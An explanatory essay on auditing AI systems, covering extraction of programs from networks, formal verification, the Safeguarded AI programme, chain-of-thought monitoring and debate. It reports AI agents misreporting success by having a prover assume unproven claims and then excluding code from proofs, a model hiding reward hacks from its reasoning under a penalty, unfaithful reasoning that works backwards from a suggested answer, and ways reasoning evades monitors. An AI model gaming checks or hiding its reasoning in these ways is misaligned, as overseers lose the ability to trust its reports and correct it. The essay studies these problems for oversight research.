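Defenders of neural networks reply that the models are complicated because the world is. A system that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 has to contain an enormous amount of knowledge about law, cookery and everything else people write about, whatever components it is built from. For many kinds of neural network, there is a decision tree that gives exactly the same answers. A person could read any single fork in that tree, but the tree may be so astronomically large that nobody could audit all of it.

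People can be unable to follow what a system does even when it is short, legible and completely faithful to its rules. *An Analogy for Interpretability* describes a hypothetical chess program that examines every possible continuation of the game and works backwards from the final positions to find the best move. Almost anyone could understand this program, and it would never lose a game that it could have won or drawn. No real computer could run it, since there are 8,902 ways to play the first three moves alone. But if one did, an opponent who had read the program would still not know why it had just sacrificed its queen. The reason would be somewhere in the tree of continuations, which is far too big for anyone to read and is, in Bennett's terms, logically deep.

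Those who favour readable parts can point to large programs that people manage to work with, such as the Unity game engine or Pixar's rendering software. Probably no single person understands all of Unity, but engineers designed it in parts with small interfaces, so someone who wants to know why an object falls through the floor can look at the collision code. Programmers also wrote good chess programs with handwritten rules for judging a position, before neural networks replaced those rules.

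These examples show that structure lets people work with far more code than they could read, but not that code structured this way could do what a language model does. A game engine covers a much narrower subject, and chess programmers gave up their handwritten rules because the networks played better. The decision tree is only a problem for the view that readable parts are enough. It leaves open whether a capable system could also be well organised.

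### Turning networks into code

If a trained network contains a simple program, researchers should be able to extract it. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automatically extracted programs from small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep a running memory. In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, the memory was always in one of four states. These corresponded to two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry, so the network had learned the method children learn at school.

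Michaud and colleagues' method turned the networks into correct Python programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to write the programs from examples, solved 30 tasks but failed 13 of the 32 that the method solved. The researchers included only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly. One step of the method scales badly, because the computer tries every way of matching memory states to bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

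Transformers are harder to convert. In 2023 Friedman, Wettig and Chen avoided part of the difficulty by training modified transformers that convert directly into readable programs. In *Weights to Code* (2026), Zhang, Bi and colleagues also designed a transformer for this purpose. It did about as well as Michaud and colleagues' method on the tasks both could handle, and it also worked on tasks with continuous quantities. Neither approach helps an auditor whose model is an ordinary transformer.

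In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers, trained in the standard way, into a variant of RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble the steps of a transformer. The translation is exact if one part of the network is simple enough. But each route that information can take through the network needs its own lines of code, and the number of routes multiplies with every layer.

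Two of Huang and colleagues' networks had learned to find the most frequent character in a piece of text. The translation of the one-layer network had 56 lines, and that of the four-layer network had 16,201,616. The researchers then removed everything that made little difference to the answers. Both programs shrank to three lines, which count how often each character occurs and choose the most common one.

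This worked well only for networks that had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They could usually extract a short program from a network that still gave the right answers on the longer inputs, but couldn't extract one from a network that failed on them. A network that has only learned a collection of tricks for short inputs may have no short program to find.

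Line counts make these programs look simpler than they are. One line can contain a whole table of numbers, and one line of a sorting program was a function that the researchers could interpret only by trying it on sample inputs. A program also counted as a success if it matched the network's answers on 90% of inputs, but an auditor might care most about the other 10%.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried something similar on real language models with up to 3 billion weights. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which determines how much every word draws on the others. For about $150, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 1,664 Python programs that imitate them, one for each head in four models. In the largest model, the best program for each head produced an attention pattern that overlapped with the real one by 79% on average. Replacing a quarter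 of the heads in three of the models with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 16%.

That figure overstates how much these programs explain. The researchers replaced the easiest heads first, and many of those do little except attend to the first word. In one of the models, deleting the first quarter of the heads did about as little damage as replacing them with programs. The programs also show only where a head attends, not what the model does with the information there.

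Defenders of neural networks are right, on the evidence so far, that translating a network into readable code doesn't make it auditable. The four-layer network had a readable translation of 16 million lines and a useful one of three lines, and the short one existed because training had found a simple rule. But the defenders would be wrong to say that design makes no difference, because Gao and colleagues' sparse networks had far smaller circuits than ordinary networks of the same ability, although the sparse networks took far more compute to train and run.

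Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple program, because its training data are so varied, but it might contain simple programs for particular tasks. If so, the three-line programs are a better guide to how an auditor might understand one of a language model's skills than to how long an explanation of the whole model would be.

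## Can people audit a short specification instead of the system?

An auditor checking whether a system obeys some rule may not need an explanation of the whole system. If a machine can check a proof that the system meets a *specification*, a precise description of what it must and must not do, people only have to read the specification and the assumptions behind the proof. Programmers have been trying this on real software for almost twenty years.

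### An operating system with a proof

seL4 is the core of an operating system, the program that controls which other programs may use the memory and the processor. (Programmers call this a kernel too, but it is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Klein (2009) reported a machine-checked proof that its code always follows an abstract specification, which implies, among other things, that it never crashes. The table gives the sizes at the time. The figures for code and proof come from Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that did the work.

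| Part of seL4 | Lines | Time to read at 500 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| C code that the proof covers | 7,500 | 15 hours |
| Abstract specification | about 4,900 | 10 hours |
| Proof | 200,000 | 10 weeks, full time |

The proof assistant Isabelle checks the proof, so nobody has to read it. But the specification is about two thirds as long as the code, so reading it instead of the code saves only five hours. The main benefit is that the proof covers every possible input, while human reviewers often miss errors even in short changes.

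A reader who cares about only one property may be able to audit a shorter statement. According to its page *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, the group has since proved high-level security properties of seL4, including that a program can't change data it has no permission to change. That property takes far less space to state than a description of everything seL4 does, but the statement depends on definitions that somebody still has to read.

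Writing the specification was about as error-prone as writing the code. In slides from a talk, Heiser (2009) lists 16 bugs that the team found by testing and about 460 found during verification. Of the 460, 160 were in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. Trying to prove the code correct exposed the errors in the specification, presumably because the code and the specification disagreed, so an error that both shared would have gone undetected.

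Verifying seL4 also took about 12 person-years, according to *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4. The paper adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a specification ten times as long would take 1,200 person-years, while ten separate modules, each with a specification as long as seL4's, would take 120. Small interfaces therefore help the people who write the proof as well as those who read the specification.

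### Bugs in verified software

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at least once.

CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof, did much better than the other compilers tested. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the testers' finding that, by early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. The errors they had found in earlier versions were in parts the proof didn't cover. CompCert's theorem can be stated in one sentence, roughly that the compiled program behaves as the original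 does, but a reader needs formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions to know exactly what this means.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified programs that coordinate many computers over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results. The bugs were in the specification, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the rest of the computer (paper quoted in a mailing-list post by Faria, 2017). The researchers searched the verified protocols for more than eight months and found no bugs in them.

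So the proofs worked as intended, and the remaining errors were in the parts that people had to get right. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification may promise too little or too much. If a network delivers the request "withdraw £50" twice, a server with a perfect proof may withdraw £100 unless the specification forbids it.

### When AI writes the code and the proof

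AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show the compiled program exits normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a particular model of the processor and of Linux.

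OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs run to about 180 million lines, which would take an auditor 180 years to read at 500 lines an hour. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. This is probably the best case so far for reading the specification instead of the system, because the specification is "it doesn't crash", which anyone can understand. But an image library that returned a blank picture for every file would also meet it.

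In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes his collection of security software, for which AI agents also wrote the specifications. The agents wrote all but 1,800 of its 77,700 lines, and an automatic prover confirmed 49,280 separate claims about the software. For most modules, the prover established only that the code would not fail while running, for example by overflowing a number, and not that it computed the right thing.

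One error was in an encryption routine that packed two bits into each number at every security level, although only the lowest level calls for two. Standard test cases for the higher levels exposed the mistake. The other error was in SSH, a protocol for secure connections, which derives its keys from several values in a fixed order. The standard puts the value H before the value X, and the agent swapped them. The connection opened normally, then failed at the first encrypted message to an independently written program. Anyone could have checked the order against the standard in a minute, but nobody had included it in the specification.

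Philipp's agents also tried to get around the prover. When one agent couldn't prove some claims, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agents excluded code from the proof in many places instead. He could not ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. An auditor of AI-written software therefore has to read the list of assumptions and exclusions as carefully as the specification.

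*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) argues that reviewers could read a 25-line specification instead of the code. This seems realistic for a single function or a narrow property. But the SSH standard that Philipp's agent misread is about 30 pages of English, and a complete formal version would not fit in 25 lines.

AI can draft specifications, but people can't yet rely on the drafts. According to a summary on ScienceToStartup, a May 2026 paper found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark, but only 81.3% also passed the benchmark's own scoring. Real systems are harder to specify, and *Specula* (2026) found that AI-written models of system code often omit important behavior and include states the system never reaches. People make such mistakes too, and *Vero* (2026) warns that even carefully curated specifications can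 contain subtle errors.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed applying this approach to powerful AI. An untrusted AI could write a program and a proof that the program meets people's specification. People would run the program only if a simple checker accepted the proof, and they would not need to understand the program or the proof.

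Both men also contributed to a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), which describes a system with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The verifier should be the easiest part to audit, since it can be a small proof checker like Lean's kernel. Finding a proof for it to check is harder when the AI is a neural network. Even for tiny networks, Gross and colleagues' short proofs gave only weak guarantees.

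Engineers may not have to prove much about the network. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes a design with a main controller, a monitor and a simpler backup controller. If the monitor hands control to the backup whenever the main controller gets close to a dangerous state, the proof can depend mostly on the monitor and the backup. This design resembles the ten-line program that blocks unapproved payments.

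The world model would probably be the longest part. Dalrymple and colleagues say it need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. A model of a power grid would have to include the generators, lines, weather and customers. No single person could check all of this, but grid engineers could check the parts they work on and compare the model's predictions with measurements.

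Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that nobody can infer a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone. One concern is that an AI searching for the best plan may find the unusual situations in which the model is wrong. If developers train the world model instead of writing it, it may also be as unreadable as the AI. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a symbolic summary alongside the learned model, with a measured error, so that people and software can analyse it. The proposal is still largely a research agenda.

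### Two specifications

The length of the specification depends on what people want to rule out. Suppose a company wants a guarantee that a program never writes outside a folder called /reports. A first attempt might be:

*For every input, every file the program writes has an address that starts with /reports/.*

This is wrong because the address /reports/../payroll also starts with /reports. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so the file ends up outside the reports folder. A link inside the folder could also redirect a write elsewhere. The specification should therefore refer to the file's real location, which a few more lines can define. It also has to cover cases where the program asks other programs to write files for it. Someone who knows file systems could read the result in minutes and try it on awkward cases. The world model for this specification describes how the operating system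 handles files.

Now suppose the company wants a guarantee that an AI system won't cause serious harm. Ammann's example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. One way to write it is

P(harm if the system acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + ε,

where P is a probability and ε is a small number that somebody has to choose. The formula is even shorter than the rule about the folder, but nobody can yet write out the definitions it needs. "Harm" would have to cover injuries, fraud, lost elections and whatever else people turn out to care about. The world model would have to predict how bodies, markets and voters respond to the system's actions. Even "does nothing" is difficult. If the AI already runs a power grid, doing nothing might cause a blackout, and a system that caused a slightly smaller blackout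 would pass.

Andrew Dickson made a broader version of this objection in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof applies to a model of the world, not the world itself, and that for the most serious threats from AI, nobody has a detailed enough model or enough data about the world's current state to initialize one. He did not expect advances in AI to remove these obstacles soon.

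Proponents can reply that a guarantee can be useful without defining harm. For a machine that makes DNA to order, specifying "never makes anything that could start an epidemic" would require a model of human biology, but specifying "never makes a sequence on this list" requires only the list and a rule for comparing sequences. Similarly, a specification for a British grid controller could require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.

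The reply works for each of these properties, but it narrows the guarantee. A new pathogen won't be on the list. A controller could keep the frequency in range by cutting power to a hospital, so engineers would have to add a line about hospitals, and then others about water pumps and railway signals. Each line might be easy to read, but no proof can show that the specification is complete. People would still rely on their own judgment about what could go wrong, though it would be written down where others could criticise it.

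### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple designed it, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

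ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI was improving faster than he expected, so there was less reason to pay a team to develop abilities that would probably arrive anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for writing and checking specifications, models and proofs. It then cancelled the second phase of its physical-world projects and made cybersecurity its first priority, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

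None of these reasons is that the physical world proved too hard to specify, so the change doesn't show that critics such as Dickson were right. But the programme has moved towards problems with shorter specifications. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. There is good evidence that this kind of verification can work. Ammann notes that software built on seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in an earlier American programme, including on a helicopter with people aboard.

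Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and that people will need help to audit them. The programme includes work on tools that look for hidden assumptions and show readers edge cases, such as the address with two dots. It still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, but is due to end in late 2027.

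## Can people oversee an AI by reading the reasoning it writes?

When nobody can write a complete specification, people can still watch what an AI system does. Many systems make this easier by writing out their reasoning, in text called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A coding agent might write, "The test fails because the date is in the wrong format, so I'll change the parser," which any programmer could follow.

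Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that developers should read this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that the method misses some misbehavior and may stop working as developers change how they build models. *Monitorability*, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it, is the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, part of the British government.)

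### Why a model writes its reasoning down

A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token it can do only a limited number of calculations in a row. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there, as a person does with long multiplication on paper. When the model can't solve a problem without these notes, the notes probably contain much of the real calculation.

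A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful when the model doesn't need it to reach an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4. The cosine is about 0.76, so the right answer is 3. An attribution graph of the computation indicated that the model had worked backwards from the suggested 4 to find a cosine that would produce it. Someone who read only the chain of thought would have seen a small rounding error.

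*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates monitorability from faithfulness. A monitor can catch a dangerous action that requires reasoning only if the incriminating part of that reasoning appears in a form the monitor can read. The paper proposes testing whether a person could read the reasoning, on the assumption that other monitors can follow any text that people can.

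### How long would one day's reasoning take to read?

AISI's recent tests included chains of thought tens of thousands of words long, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most tasks need far less. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and each gives an AI agent ten tasks a day. If every task produces 20,000 words of reasoning, and people read at the 238 words a minute that Suzuki and Wang assumed, one day's output takes

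1,000 tasks × 20,000 words ÷ 238 words a minute ≈ 84,000 minutes = 1,400 hours.

The table repeats this for shorter reasoning. The number of tasks and the lengths are assumptions, so a company could substitute its own.

| Words of reasoning per task | Hours to read one day's output | Full-time readers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35 | 4 to 5 |
| 2,000 | 140 | 18 |
| 20,000 | 1,400 | 175 |

In the last row, the company would need more readers than it has employees. These figures are too low, because an agent's transcript also contains the code it wrote, the web pages it opened and the output of the programs it ran. Someone looking for a mistake would also have to read more slowly than 238 words a minute.

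Customers often can't read the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what AI companies offered in May 2026, according to their documentation. OpenAI gave users a summary of the reasoning and a count of the hidden tokens. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary written by a model, but several of its models, including Fable and Mythos, returned neither unless the customer asked. A summary takes much less time to read, but a customer who has only the summary can't check what it left out. Park and colleagues' experiment showed that readers are bad at noticing a missing step.

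### Does longer reasoning help a monitor?

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025. Their monitor was another language model, a kind of reader that the next section covers. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reuses six of their tests, which are of three types:

- The researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint about the answer, and the monitor has to work out from the reasoning whether the hint influenced the model.
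- The monitor has to identify steps the model needed, such as the theorems it applied.
- The monitor has to predict whether the model will admit that information is missing or misleadingly claim to have finished.

Guan and colleagues found that most leading models could be monitored fairly easily, but not perfectly, and that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. They also compared two models that performed equally well, a large one that reasoned briefly and a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power overall.

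So a company that wants more evidence of what its agents are doing may have to accept more text. The extra evidence is worth the added length if a machine reads the text, but not if the 175 readers above have to.

Concise reasoning can also be harder to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weaker models could finish a task when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. Across 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models, the reasoning of the best-performing models and of the most efficient ones helped the weaker models least. Reasoning that helped a weaker model finish a task also tended to be easier for weak monitors to check, at least in mathematics and logic. The effect was smaller when the reasoning depended on facts.

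Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that send information through the same layers several times before writing each token. Going from four loops to eight lets such a model calculate more without writing more. On most of the eight tasks, the reasoning stayed about the same length, and changes in length were not significantly correlated with changes in monitorability. So a developer who told a model to write more might get only padding.

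Length may also help oversight. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the longer models reasoned, the worse they became at controlling what their chain of thought contained, and AISI's tests found the same. Recent models are better than earlier ones at following an instruction to leave something out, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. It is unclear how much this helps, because *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability varied from test to test.

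### Reasoning that people can't follow

Developers often train models by rewarding them for correct final answers, whatever reasoning they write first. Nothing in this training keeps that reasoning in normal English. OpenAI's model o3, for example, learned to write phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose had GPT-4o grade the legibility of reasoning from 14 models and found that many lapsed into text that was hard or impossible to follow. Their final answers were still readable, so a user who saw only the answers would not have known that the reasoning was illegible.

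One striking result was partly an artefact. When another researcher reran the DeepSeek R1 test with a different hosting company, the share of very illegible reasoning fell from about 20% to zero, and the model answered slightly more questions correctly. The first company had probably been running the model badly. Jose accepted the criticism and said the paper's claims were too strong.

Illegible reasoning happens, as in o3, but this study is now weak evidence about how common it is. The strange text may serve a purpose as a private shorthand, or it may be a habit that training never removed because it did no harm. An auditor would worry much more about the shorthand, but can't tell the two apart by reading.

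### Hard problems solved without visible reasoning

A chain of thought is most informative when the model needs it to solve the problem, and models can now solve much harder problems without one. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网. The best earlier model had solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

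These times are the student's, and planning a harmful action in the real world may need different abilities from solving a competition problem. A model that can reason without writing may also still write its reasoning down when it is free to. But the result weakens the argument that a dangerous plan would have to appear in the written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about misbehavior than that of earlier models.

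In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured two abilities that should make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and controlling its written reasoning when told to. The first improved as base models got better at predicting text, and with some changes to the network's design. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could improve the second. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

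The first cause is the most worrying because developers train base models to get better at prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. draganover also mentions reports that Astra is a looped model. If so, both its training and its design may have helped it to work without writing out its reasoning.

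### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

Developers can also reward a model for solutions that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first left out this reward. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. Its solutions got longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

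They then trained a strong model together with a weak one that had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training:

1. The weak model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The strong model plays one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the weak model. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that do so.
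3. The weak model trains again, with the new incorrect solutions included, and the next round begins.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round calculated 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, another made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, or 15, and then correctly multiplied by 5 to get 75. A reader who checks only the arithmetic will accept the third-round solution.

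To test whether this helped people, the researchers gave 75 of them 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgments. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on solutions from less heavily trained models. On the helpful model's solutions, they were about as accurate as on solutions written before any of this training.

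The helpful model's accuracy improved only half as much as that of the model trained purely for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the two models solved 60% and 80% of problems, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

A person reading 238 words a minute gets through about 180 words in 45 seconds, so some of the errors may have come from solutions that were too long to finish. People with more time might have done better. The problems were also easy and had known answers, which the training requires. The experiment offers some encouragement, but little more, to an auditor who has to check a long argument about an open question.

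Kirchner and colleagues suggested a way to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to write readable solutions. One model could solve the problem without having to be readable, and a second could rewrite its solution for readers. Kim and Lee built this with small, older models. The first model solved 57.0% of the test problems, and accuracy was 56.9% after translation. A model trained to solve and explain at once, using roughly Kirchner and colleagues' earlier method, solved only 22.3%. The translated solutions generally became shorter and better organised over the rounds of training, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

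The paper calls a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same answer as the original. This is a much weaker standard than showing how the first model reached that answer. The translator is free to find a better argument, as with ChatGPT's Lean version of a faulty proof. That is fine for someone who wants to know whether Shawna's father is 45, but it would not help someone who wants to know why an agent deleted a file, since the readable account might give a reason the agent never had.

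### Penalising what a model writes

Training the chain of thought itself carries another risk, which Google has tried to measure. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* also affected the written reasoning. A model that hacks its reward takes a shortcut that scores well without doing the task properly. In a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the report gives these changes over the run:

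- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model had hacked 1,000 times at the start, and the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. Its reasoning would have mentioned 888 hacks at the start and about 801 out of 1,260 at the end. A person reading the reasoning would have seen the number of mentioned hacks fall by about 10% while the model hacked more, and a person counting suspicious words would have seen an even larger fall.

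Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning it in the other run. That is a good reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Reasoning may become harder to monitor even if developers don't train it directly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that rewards that fail to capture what developers want can have this effect. It also notes that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes how it writes answers can affect its reasoning too.

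Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded reasoning for how much information it gave about the model's own output, whether that output was good or bad. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's approval, and a model about to take a shortcut would gain by saying so. Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models less monitorable, in one case by compressing it, and the reward improved monitorability in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning hadn't been degraded.

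This seems a better target than punishing suspicious words, because leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning would lower the reward. But a chain of thought could give a machine that reads every word a lot of information about the answer and still take a person an hour and a half to read.

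## Can a long explanation be checked without reading all of it?

Sernau's readable edition of the Riemann proof has about 300,000 lines. If an argument with that many steps were written in ordinary English, no proof assistant could check it. If one step were wrong, an auditor with time to check 1,000 steps could find the error only if whoever or whatever chose those steps included the wrong one.

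### Random sampling

The simplest method is to check a random sample of the steps. If 1% of the steps are wrong, an auditor who checks 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong step (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This chance is about the same whether the argument has 30,000 steps or 30 million.

But if only one step in 300,000 is wrong, 1,000 checks find it about 0.3% of the time.

| Share of steps that are wrong | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
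|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| A single step in 300,000 | 285,000 |

Checking a random sample of steps works when an argument fails only if many of its steps are wrong. It suits a company's expenses, where one false receipt barely changes the total, better than a proof, which one false step can ruin. If a company's agents do 1,000 tasks a day, reading 30 of the transcripts at random could reveal a habit of cutting corners, but it would have only a 3% chance of catching a single act of sabotage.

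The auditor must also recognise a wrong step. If they notice only half of the wrong steps they check, as Fregnan's code reviewers roughly did, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one, instead of 95%. Some errors don't show in any single step. The line that added 1 to the counter looked fine until someone read another routine.

### Probabilistically checkable proofs

Computer scientists can rewrite a formal proof so that one error shows up almost everywhere. Take a text that consists of two numbers, 3 and 5, and continue it as a straight line:

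3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 19, 21

If somebody changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes

3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27, 30.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the long texts differ in nine places out of ten even though the short ones differ in only one out of two. Longer original texts need curves instead of lines. Two different curves, each determined by a text of 1,000 numbers, cross at most 999 times. If both curves are written out at a million points, they differ at more than 99.9% of them, even if the original texts differed in only one number.

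In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, the author writes the proof as curves like these. The requirement that every step follow the rules becomes an equation between curves. If even one step breaks a rule, the two sides of the equation are different curves, and a checker who looks up a few random points will probably see that they disagree. The checker also looks up a few more points to test whether the text really describes a curve, since a dishonest author could write something that doesn't.

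In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and others proved that any formal proof can be rewritten, without becoming enormously longer, so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. The checker rejects a false claim at least half the time, so after 20 independent repeats a false claim has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

The method needs a formal claim because somebody has to turn the rules into equations. That is possible for the rules of logic, but nobody has an equation for whether an investment is prudent. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the classical results don't apply directly to a calculation that includes human judgments, because nobody can see how people reach those judgments.

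Guan and colleagues have a partial solution for calculations whose result would stay the same if a small share of the human judgments in them changed. The AI first commits, in encoded form, to all the answers it claims a person would give, and the checker compares a random few with a real person's answers. Between questions, the checker resets the AI to a saved state so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another. The method fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere the checker doesn't reset. In a test where a simple image classifier stood in for the person, the checker needed about 76 judgments, while the largest calculation used 67 million.

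These look-ups would not help anyone understand an argument better, because each one shows a number on a curve rather than a step of reasoning. They would also add little as a check on the Riemann proof, since con-leche checked all of it in about three minutes. They might be more useful for libraries of a billion lines, which few people could recheck in full.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems look for errors in each other's arguments. The systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

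"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which someone asks two systems where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person then has to judge one claim about passports instead of everything about Alaska and Bali.

The debaters can find one wrong step among 300,000 by repeatedly halving the argument. Alice, who is defending it, states what it has established by the midpoint. Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After 19 rounds only one step is left, because 2¹⁹ is 524,288, which is more than 300,000. The person then judges that step.

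If Alice has written out the whole argument, Bob can point directly to the faulty step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for a formal calculation with 300,000 simple steps, the judge then needs to read only 22 bits. Nineteen bits identify the step Bob disputes, and the other three give its result and its two inputs.

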